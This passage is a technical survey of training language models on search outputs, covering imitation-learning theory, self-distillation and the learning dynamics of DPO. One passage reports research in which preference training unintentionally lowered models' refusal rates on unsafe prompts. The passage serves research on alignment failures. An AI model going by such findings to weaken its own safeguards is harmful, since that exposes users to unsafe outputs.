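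Tree search usually values a step by the average result of the visits below it, and those visits increasingly go to the best continuations. In the pen problem, 101 of 110 visits succeed, so the search values the starting point at 0.92, although the policy succeeds from there only 10 percent of the time. Suppose this position has a sibling from which every continuation succeeds half of the time. The search ranks the first position higher, but the policy would do better from the sibling. The search's label is right only if training also teaches the policy the good continuation. Sampling a fixed number of independent completions from each position would measure how often the current policy succeeds.

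Visit counts are a worse guide to quality because they also reflect the policy's existing preferences. If two steps have the same value, the formula for p gives them their original probabilities, so a step with a probability of 0.9 gets about nine times as many visits as one with 0.1. Xie and colleagues use visit counts to set how certain each label is. Under the selection rule above, this would favor whichever of two steps with nearly equal value the policy already takes more often. DPO measures change from the reference policy, so it would add this preference on top of the reference policy's own.

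Using every pair of siblings overcounts heavily expanded prefixes even more than a plain sum over steps does, because a prefix with six continuations has 15 possible pairs and a prefix with two has only one. If the search fixes its branching in advance, the lemma suggests drawing one random pair of siblings at each branch point and multiplying its loss by the weight W of the shared prefix. On average, each branching prefix then counts as often as the policy reaches it. Choosing the best and worst siblings instead would keep the prefixes balanced but change which steps the loss compares. If the branching depends on outcomes, the weights are only approximate.

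These weights matter less for a more flexible model, and they can't supply comparisons at prefixes that the data leave out. In the pen problem, if a pipeline takes its pairs only along the best path, the first pair compares the two openings, and every later pair continues from the correct one. But at the start of the round, the policy begins with "each pen costs €2" nine times out of ten, and the data contain no example of how to recover from that mistake.

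## Learning from a searcher: imitation theory, games and on-policy distillation

A policy trained on a search's best path learns to continue from good prefixes but gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Researchers first analyzed this problem in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's decisions. A language model's state is the prompt plus the prefix, so a mistake stays in the state for the rest of the response.

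The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action at every state in the expert's trajectories. Supervised fine-tuning on searched solutions is behavior cloning with the search as the expert. When the learner acts alone, one mistake can take it to a state unlike any in its training data. This is a form of covariate shift caused by the learner's own actions, and it appears only after training.

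Applying these results to DPO is an inference, because DPO is not behavior cloning. But the preferred half of its loss resembles behavior cloning in that it raises next-token probabilities only at prefixes of the preferred response. If the policy wrote the rejected response, the loss also trains on the policy's own prefixes, but there it only lowers the probability of what the policy wrote and provides no alternative to imitate.

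### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived an error bound for behavior cloning that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert, measured on the expert's states, and εₜ the rate at step t, so that the εₜ add up to Tε. Until its first disagreement, the learner follows the expert's path, so it first leaves that path at step t with probability at most εₜ. After that, it may pay the full cost at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Therefore

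extra cost of cloning ≤ Σ εₜ · T = T²ε

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which errors do grow this way. The example's formula describes, for instance, a sequence in which each bit should repeat the previous one, so a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it. With ε = 0.001 and 200 steps, a learner makes 0.2 mistakes on average if it always sees the correct previous bit, but about 18 if it reads its own output, against a bound of 40. Over 2,000 steps, the learner that reads its own output makes about 755 mistakes on average.

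Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is ordinary cloning. In each later round, the learner acts, the expert labels every state the learner visited with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the data so far.

To see why this helps, let ε now be the disagreement rate on the learner's own states. Imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u, the most that one wrong action can add when the expert acts from then on. Adding up all T handovers gives

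extra cost with DAgger ≤ uTε

For 200 steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 if u = 1 and 1 if u = 5. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

The full theorem needs about uT rounds and guarantees the result, up to a constant, for the best policy produced in those rounds. Its ε is the lowest error that a single policy in the model class can achieve on all the collected states. Training on the learner's states makes the bound depend on this error, which can still be large. The proof also assumes unlimited trajectories in each round, although a finite version exists. It requires a strongly convex loss too, which neural networks don't have as a function of their weights.

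DAgger also needs an expert that can act from any state the learner reaches. A search can do this more easily than a person because it can start from any prefix, though each label requires a separate search. In the pen problem, the policy would write "each pen costs €2", and the search would look for the best continuation, perhaps a remark that €2 was the price of three pens. A refiner that rewrites the whole answer doesn't provide this label. If it keeps the first half of a draft, the first new token is a DAgger-style label because it follows a prefix the policy wrote, but every later prefix includes tokens the refiner wrote.

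### When cloning is enough

The quadratic bound assumes a penalty at every step. If a checker only passes or fails the final answer, the total penalty is at most 1, so leaving the expert's path adds at most 1 instead of T. The cloning bound is then Tε, the same as DAgger's with u = 1. DAgger keeps an advantage only if the learner can recover from mistakes. If the search could still solve the pen problem 90 percent of the time after the wrong opening, that mistake would add only 0.1 to the expected penalty.

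Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, go further and show that the quadratic penalty partly reflects how earlier proofs measured error. They analyze cloning with log loss, the usual loss for language models. With n trajectories from a deterministic expert, |Π| policies in the model class and total rewards of at most R, the learner falls short of the expert by at most about

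R · log|Π| / n

The earlier analysis has an extra factor of T because it bounds the average error per step and then assumes that an error at any step can ruin the whole trajectory. Log loss is summed over the trajectory, so it bounds the probability of leaving the expert's path at any step. That probability is about log|Π|/n regardless of the trajectory's length, so the shortfall grows only linearly in T even with a reward at every step (R = T). Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert online can improve on this.

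In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's normalized shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Results for small language-generation tasks were similar but less clear.

The result requires that the model class contain the expert and that all steps share one set of parameters. A language model shares its parameters across steps, but it may be unable to match a search that uses hundreds of model calls per decision, or a refiner that is given a draft. The strong form of the result also covers only deterministic experts. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for experts that act randomly. Much as with DPO in the ideal case, an exactly correct model can learn from states generated by another policy, and the argument for using its own states depends on how far the model falls short.

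### Atari and Hex

Games allow a direct test because a search can label any position. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (2014), Guo, Singh and colleagues trained networks to imitate a tree search, which cut the time needed to choose a move from seconds to about a ten-thousandth of a second. One network learned from 800 complete games played by the search. Another learned from 200 such games, then played 200 itself while the search labeled every state. It then retrained and repeated the process until it also had 800 games. Guo and colleagues describe the second method as a special case of DAgger.

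| Game | Search's games only | Learner's games added | Search itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,342 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 175 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 558 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 11,574 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 2,273 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 672 | 670 | 2,354 |

Both networks trained on the same number of episodes, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of whose states were used. Training on the learner's own states raised the average score by 8 to 23 percent in four games and made little difference in the other three. It closed 43 percent of the gap to the search in Seaquest, about a fifth in Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, and almost none in Beam Rider. Hidden context caused part of the remaining gap. The search planned with the emulator's exact internal state, while the networks saw only the last four frames, and no choice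 of training states can supply the missing information.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, ran a similar experiment with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A network first learned from 100,000 positions labeled by a tree search. Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions from the network's own play improved it by 120 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of games against the earlier version. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. This is weaker evidence than the Atari comparison because the experiment had no control trained on 300,000 extra positions from the search's play.

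The form of the label mattered too. One network learned to predict only the search's chosen move, while another learned to predict the share of visits that each move received. They predicted the chosen move almost equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so the network can give up accuracy where a mistake does little harm. A preference pair that keeps only the best and worst steps loses this information.

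### Why AlphaZero can train on the search's own games

Anthony and colleagues' Expert Iteration adds a second loop. The network plays against itself, the search labels the positions, the network trains on those labels, and the improved network guides the next search. The online version, which keeps all earlier data, would reduce to DAgger if the search stayed fixed. Because the search improves, the network can surpass the original expert. A search guided by the trained network won 97 percent of its games against the unguided search.

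AlphaZero uses a similar loop but takes its positions from games that the tree search plays against itself. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the network as learning to predict the moves and results of these games. The network alone would play differently and reach other positions, so by the argument for DAgger these games look like the wrong training data.

Learning from search works for AlphaZero mainly because it also searches when it competes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives its search speed in chess as 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish. AlphaZero combines the same network and search in competition as in its training games. If the network favors a bad move, the search can usually reject it before it is played. A language model that trains on searched solutions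 and then answers directly has no search to catch its mistakes. Deploying it with the same search would remove much of the mismatch, but every answer would require more computation.

The loop has other advantages. Each search starts from the latest network and, as the analysis by Grill and colleagues implies, is penalized for moving away from it. Random noise in the training games adds variety to the positions. The rules determine exactly who won, so repeated training can correct an overrated move, whereas a language-model judge with a consistent bias may reinforce the same error in every round. AlphaZero's success is therefore good evidence for training on search when the search stays in use and the final score is reliable, but much weaker evidence for training policies that have to work without search.

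### Teachers that stay close to the learner

An expert's best action can be too hard for the learner to imitate. *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (He, Daumé and Eisner, 2012) replaces it with an action that is good and reasonably likely under the learner. At each state, the coach recommends the action that maximizes λ times the learner's score minus the action's cost. λ shrinks during training, so the recommendations move toward the expert's.

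The same rule applies to whole responses in the running example, with log-probability as the learner's score and reward in place of negative cost. For the original policy, the coach recommends B when λ is between 0.62 and 0.97, C between 0.09 and 0.62, and D only below 0.09. The learner can therefore train on B and C before it has to attempt D, a one-in-a-million response.

Guided policy search, which Levine and Koltun introduced for robot control in 2013, developed in a similar direction. A planner finds good trajectories and a neural network learns from them. Later versions alternate between improving the plan and training the network, and penalize the planner for choosing trajectories far from those the network would produce.

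Both methods use a worse teacher to reduce imitation error, which helps if the error falls by more than the teacher's quality does. Best-of-N selection makes this tradeoff automatically, because its KL divergence from the policy is always below log N, while a refiner's divergence has no such limit.

### Cloning and correction traces in language models

Training a language model to imitate a much stronger one can make it worse. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned three models on solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for about 15,000 math problems. Average accuracy on six math benchmarks fell from 17.8 to 8.2 percent for a small Llama model, from 37.8 to 23.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 65.8 to 41.5 for Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised average accuracy for all three. Liao and colleagues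 attribute the drops to overfitting to the training data, but the experiment can't distinguish overfitting from compounding errors.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues provided a more specific test in 2024 with SCoRe, a method for teaching models to correct themselves. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of wrong answers followed by corrections. The model got better at correcting the mistakes it had made before training but worse at correcting the ones it made afterwards. DAgger's theory predicts this failure, since training had changed the model's first answers and the corrections no longer matched them. Fine-tuned models also tended to make only minor edits in their second attempt. SCoRe instead uses reinforcement learning on both attempts as the current model writes them, and rewards improvement from the first to the second.

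### On-policy self-distillation

In DAgger, the expert gives one action at each state, whereas in on-policy distillation a teacher gives a probability for every possible next token after each prefix the student wrote. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information. Three versions from 2026 differ mainly in what that information is. Two of them are SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), which gives the teacher a demonstration, and OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), which gives it a verified solution.

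The third is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The model answers prompt x, and the environment returns feedback f, such as a runtime error. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, f can include that solution as well. The same model then rereads its answer y with f in the prompt, and training minimizes

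loss = Σ over tokens t of KL( π(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) )

while treating the second distribution as fixed. In one example, a model has to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in view, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of its code that sets the end of the range, and it does so without writing a new answer.

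SDPO uses the hidden context only for scoring. The model writes the response without it, so the prefixes are the ones the policy itself reaches. In refinement methods such as Reflective Preference Optimization, the model writes the response with a hint, and the loss is then computed without the hint.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an off-policy version, in which the informed copy writes new answers and the student fine-tunes on the correct ones. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming. The last column averages four tests of other abilities.

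| Training | Programming accuracy (%) | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the informed copy's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

SDPO gained 6.1 points more than off-policy self-distillation and lost about half as much elsewhere, even though the off-policy version generated twice as many responses. SDPO's improving teacher doesn't seem to explain its advantage over training on the initial model's answers, since SDPO with a frozen teacher also reached 48.8 percent at its best checkpoint. A more serious complication is that SDPO learns from probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, while fine-tuning learns only from the tokens the teacher wrote. In an ablation, this denser signal contributed substantially to SDPO's result. The comparison therefore supports the full on-policy design but doesn't show how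 much of the 6.1 points comes from training on the model's own prefixes.

In another ablation, the student reached 48.3 percent when the teacher's context contained a successful solution and the environment's output, but 44.5 percent when it also contained the student's original attempt. Before training, new answers written by the teacher produced the same environment output as the student's attempt 30 percent of the time when the attempt was in context, compared with 10 percent when it wasn't. A refiner that works from a draft may similarly tend to repeat the draft's mistake.

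*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses refinements only as context for the teacher. The model solves a problem, then solves it again with its first solution in view. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, sees one of these two solutions and scores fresh attempts by the student. This training used no correct answers and raised average accuracy on five math competitions from 34.8 to 42.0 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 60.1 to 64.2 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. The models trained on the same unlabeled questions used to test them, so the figures don't measure how well the gains carry over to new problems.

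This works only if refinement improves answers on average. If refinement fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b, repeating it makes accuracy converge to f/(f + b). With f = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the limit is 80 percent, so a model that started at 90 percent would get worse.

### What an informed teacher teaches

DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert knowing what to do in the learner's states. Having a correct solution doesn't always give a model that ability. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined OPSD's frozen teacher on wrong answers by Qwen3-8B in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*. Even though the teacher could see the verified solution, it assigned a 94.5 percent probability to ending the response where the wrong answer ended. Where the student had started to reconsider, with words such as "Wait", the teacher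 assigned those words a probability of only 22 percent.

Yin and colleagues therefore update the teacher to match the student after every round. They also train on shorter rewrites of the student's answers. With both, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.0 percent on four math competitions, 35.6 points more than with OPSD. The two methods also place the solution in different parts of the prompt, but in a separate comparison, updating the teacher every round still worked better than freezing it.

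Hübotter and colleagues found the opposite. With a fully updated teacher, SDPO peaked at 36.1 percent and eventually became unstable, while frozen and slowly updated teachers reached 48.8 to 50.6 percent. The two systems use different feedback, losses and prompts, so the right update schedule probably depends on these details. Neither result justifies assuming that a better-informed copy is a reliable expert.

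Much of an informed teacher's signal can also reflect style. A solution in the teacher's prompt makes that solution's wording and structure more likely, and the loss adds up these small preferences over every token. If they contribute 0.02 at each of 200 tokens and the mistake contributes 1, style has four times the weight of the mistake. This is not inevitable, since SDPO's signal was close to zero on most tokens in the examples that Hübotter and colleagues inspected. Short feedback about a specific error probably affects style less than a complete solution does.

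Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, prove that a related bias persists even at the optimum. They consider a frozen teacher that sees a correct demonstration d, and add a KL penalty of strength β toward the original policy π₀. The best student is then

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( s(y)/(1 + β) )

where s(y) is the average over demonstrations of log[π₀(y | x, d)/π₀(y | x)]. This has the same form as the optimum of preference training, but a log-ratio takes the place of the reward. DPO learns the same kind of ratio when a refiner writes every preferred response and the label only records who wrote it. On-policy sampling corrects the prefixes in both cases without making the ratio a measure of quality.

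Suppose a policy gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the demonstrations are its own correct answers. Three-quarters of the demonstrations then show the first solution. If a demonstration doubles the probability of the solution it shows and halves that of the other, the optimum without a KL penalty makes the first solution six times as likely as the second, up from three times. A second round with the updated model and the same effect raises the ratio to about 16. The optimum of reinforcement learning with equal rewards for correct answers would keep the ratio at three.

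Experiments on science questions show the same pattern. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct.

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

Averaging over three teachers with different demonstrations didn't restore pass@16, and neither did more varied demonstrations from other models in a separate path-finding task. The lower pass@16 can outweigh a better first answer for a developer who trains in rounds. Best-of-16 selection with a perfect checker would solve 84.0 percent of the questions with the GRPO-trained Olmo model but 75.5 percent with the self-distilled one, so the next round would have less to learn from. Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not test feedback such as runtime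 errors, which describes the student's own attempt and may not favor common solutions in the same way.

### Hints for problems the policy never solves

On-policy training has little to work with when the policy always fails. In GRPO, a group of responses with equal rewards provides no signal. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G responses contains both successes and failures with probability

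1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight responses, this is 8 percent for p = 0.01 and 99 percent for p = 0.5. SDPO has the same difficulty if its only feedback is a successful attempt. Error messages help because they provide information even when every attempt fails. On programming problems where 64 attempts by the base model produced a solution less than 3 percent of the time, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling.

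Another approach is to make the problem temporarily easier. In SAGE, proposed by Liao and colleagues, when all of the model's attempts fail, it turns a reference solution into a short plan and tries again with the plan in its prompt. If it still fails, it gets a more detailed plan. With the Llama model, the share of training problems that never produced a correct attempt fell from 40 percent under GRPO to 30 percent. Its average math accuracy without a plan in the prompt was 23.9 percent, compared with 21.9 under GRPO, and the two Qwen models gained 1.2 and 1.3 points. SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. A faster version took 1.2 times as long and kept part of the gain.

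SAGE also provides a rare direct test of hidden context. The standard version samples responses with the hint in the prompt and keeps it there when computing the loss. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on a set of very hard problems with and without the hint in the loss. Removing it from the loss, with the sampling unchanged, lowered average accuracy on the six math benchmarks from 59.2 to 56.5 percent. Many refinement pipelines for DPO also sample responses with extra context and then leave that context out of the loss. DPO has a different loss, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the mismatch is the same.

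Some methods use the beginning of a correct solution as the hint. The expert then supplies the states and the learner supplies the actions, the reverse of DAgger. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *ADHint* that putting hinted and unhinted attempts in the same group can be harmful. Hinted attempts succeed more often, so they dominate the update, and the model learns to imitate and complete someone else's solutions. In one run, rewards with hints kept rising while rewards without them collapsed. *ADHint* gives longer prefixes to harder problems, adjusts the rewards for the difference in difficulty, and reduces the influence of hint tokens that are unlike the model's own text. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 50.3 percent on six image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 48.0 for GRPO. Three earlier solution-prefix methods scored below GRPO in the same tests.

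Keeping the hint in the loss makes training on-policy for the hinted prompt, but users will give the model the unhinted one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a correct response depends on its hint by the log of its probability with the hint divided by its probability without it. Let ρ be the average of this quantity over correct hinted responses, and let p_h and p be the success rates with and without the hint. Then

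ρ = log(p_h/p) + KL(correct responses with the hint ‖ correct responses without it)

The KL term can't be negative, so p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ). Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints that produce a mix of successes and failures while keeping ρ low. If the hint is "Try factoring the left-hand side", the solver still has to find the factors itself. A hint that gives the factors removes that important step.

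The inequality describes the policy before it trains on the hinted response, so it doesn't guarantee that training will transfer. It also implies that a very effective hint can't have a low ρ. Raising success from 0.1 percent to 50 percent requires a ρ of at least 6.2. If D were the only acceptable answer in the running example, the refiner would have a ρ of 13.1, and the bound would be one in a million, the probability that D already had. A developer can control the KL term by choosing hints that lead to the kind of correct answer the policy might have written anyway. Whether the training then transfers has to be tested. In SAGE's training of the Llama model, fewer problems needed a hint as training went on.

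## What happens inside an update when the preferred response is improbable

The theory of DPO describes the policy that training should reach, but real training takes a limited number of steps and changes parameters that all responses share. During training, the preferred response can become less likely, and most of the probability that the rejected response loses can go to responses that aren't in the data. Both are concerns for pairs from search, because the policy may almost never give the preferred response.

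### The DPO gradient

For a single pair, let m be the difference between the two log-ratios in the loss:

m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

The loss is −log σ(βm), and gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The factor σ(−βm) is one half at the start of a round and shrinks as m grows. It multiplies both terms, so the loss pushes the preferred response's log-probability up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one's down, however probable either response is.

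The loss depends only on m, so if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls just as much as if the preferred response had become five times as likely and the rejected one had stayed the same. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also notes that two policies can improve the same preference objective while moving probability in very different ways.

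In the running example, D is preferred to A. If the model stores a separate score, or logit, for each response, and each probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, the update raises D's logit, lowers A's by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. After a shift of 1, A has lost 0.238 of its probability. B receives 83 percent of that, C receives 17 percent, and D gets less than two parts in 100,000. The table shows what happens if training on this pair continues with β = 0.1.

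| Logit shift | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 0.05 | less than 10⁻⁶ | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

When the loss has more than halved, D still appears only once in 2,000 responses, while B, which isn't in the pair, has 82 percent of the probability. The policy has improved only because B is better than A, and if B were worse, the same updates would have made the policy worse. At a shift of 15, m is 30, the value at which training on Bradley–Terry labels for a reward gap of 3 would stop. D then has 92 percent of the probability, compared with 31 percent at the optimum of the full objective, because the comparisons contain no information about how good C is.

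### How the preferred response can lose probability

With a separate logit for each response, an update on one pair always makes the preferred response more likely. A language model has no such logits, and a change that affects one response affects others too. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step changes them in proportion to

preferred: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

rejected: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

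The preferred response therefore loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². This requires the rejected response's gradient to be longer than the preferred one's and to point in a similar direction. If the preferred gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the changes are −0.6 for the preferred response and −2.4 for the rejected one. Both responses become less likely, but the loss falls because the rejected one drops faster.

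Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was benign because the probability moved to variants such as "yes".

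The way a language model computes logits helps explain the first result. The model summarizes the text so far in a vector, its hidden state, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of that state with a vector for the token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes its hidden state along the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the token vectors lie on a single axis of agreement, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, which points toward "Yes". If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, moving the hidden state one unit in that direction changes them to 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03. The model has learned the preference, since "No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never" instead of 8.5 times, but "Yes" has also become about six times as likely as before.

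For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

This is the condition for displacement given above, with hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation treats hidden states as if training could adjust them directly, so it needed an empirical test. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Preferred responses gained probability in the sets with low scores, and lost more of it as the scores rose.

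The clearest harm came from safety training on on-policy data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, and DPO trained it to prefer refusals. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After training, the model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts had fallen from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Training on responses written by various other models and labeled by people caused no such drop, and it made the preferred responses more likely. Sampling both responses from the policy therefore does not prevent displacement.

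### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training pushes down an already unlikely output. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to each one's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, often while all the others lose probability.

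Suppose the four responses in the running example are four possible next tokens. Pushing down D with a step of size 1 barely changes D's probability, which was already near zero, but it raises A from 0.70 to 0.79 and lowers B from 0.25 to 0.18 and C from 0.05 to 0.03. Pushing down A with a step of the same size lowers A to 0.58 and raises all the others. The harm thus depends mainly on how likely the *rejected* token was.

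In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response cancels this side effect at the first token where the two responses differ, because both tokens follow the same text. Only the changes to two logits shown in the earlier table remain. After that token, the responses have different prefixes, and those of the rejected response receive only the downward push, so squeezing can occur at each of them.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters by tracking the probabilities of many kinds of responses, including rephrasings that were never in the training data. During DPO on responses from other sources, nearly every response they tracked became less likely, and the lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. They measured this by recording the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the preferred responses. The total rose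 from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). These tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may explain why some models begin to repeat phrases.

Later work broadly supports this account. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why on-policy DPO tends to do better, because the policy usually assigns high probability to rejected responses that it generated. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that handle images and text when the rejected response is an "easy negative" that the model can already distinguish from the preferred one. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where errors grow quickly when training lowers a response's probability, and proposes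 an optimizer that avoids such regions.

For search data, this makes the source of the rejected response at least as important as the source of the preferred one. A refinement pair avoids the worst case if the rejected response is the policy's own draft, but may not if it comes from a different, weaker model, as in the Olmo 3 data. Still, a developer shouldn't simply remove the downward push on rejected responses. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that, later in training, this push influences the model's behavior outside the training distribution, and suggests that it may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

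### Nearly identical pairs

A revised response often shares most of its text with the draft, as in SPAR's example of a story revised only at the end. Each shared token before the change follows the same text in both responses, so its two contributions to the gradient cancel exactly, and only the ending contributes to the update. CLAIR, which asks a stronger model for a minimal revision, and its companion loss APO build on the same idea.

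The drawback is that the shared tokens still count toward the response's probability. Suppose that a story has 500 of them and that, as a side effect of learning the new ending, each one's log-probability falls by 0.01. The total drop of 5 outweighs a gain of 3 on the last line. This could well be harmless, since the probability may go to other wordings of the plot with the right ending. A change early in the response causes another problem, because the shared tokens after it follow slightly different text. Training then raises a token's probability in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical one, so the two updates mostly cancel.

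A revision worded much like its draft will not necessarily cause displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute displacement to similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways. In Razin and colleagues' tests, edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement, but CHES did. Changing "€24" to "€8" in the pen problem is a tiny edit, but the model may represent the two answers quite differently. In the refusal data, pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers. A revision that turns a failure into a success is more like the mixed pairs, while one that only rewords the draft is more like two refusals.

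CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the preferred one, because the hidden states of different responses usually have positive dot products. A revision that shortens a draft may therefore be riskier than one that lengthens it.

### Which side of the pair comes from the policy

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, compare all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy responses. The title refers to a drastic drop in the rejected response's likelihood, degradation into merely suppressing it, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses. Their explanation starts from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

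(∂loss/∂π⁻) / (∂loss/∂π⁺) = −π⁺/π⁻

As the rejected response becomes rare, the derivative of the loss with respect to its probability grows without limit, while the derivative for the preferred response goes to zero. This proves little on its own, because training adjusts logits rather than probabilities. A rare response's probability barely moves when its logit changes, which cancels the growth. According to an appendix to the paper, the gradients from the two responses are on the same scale for individual tokens. The three properties describe what happens better than they explain it.

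The toy model in the paper is a small neural network with four prompts and ten responses, two of which never appear in the data. On-policy responses started with a probability of 0.12 and off-policy ones with 0.02. During training, the preferred responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the unseen responses gained. This shift was mildest when both the preferred and rejected responses were on-policy, in which case the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6.

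Yan and colleagues then trained two Baichuan2 language models on math problems. For the on-policy pairs, GPT-4 chose the best and worst of eight answers by the model. In the off-policy pairs, the preferred response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one came from a Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on two math tests, and the change in average log-probability per token for the 33-billion-parameter model.

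| Preferred | Rejected | 13B | 33B | Change, preferred | Change, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 32.2 | 44.5 | – | – |
| Policy | Policy | 37.1 | 47.5 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset | Policy | 32.9 | 44.2 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
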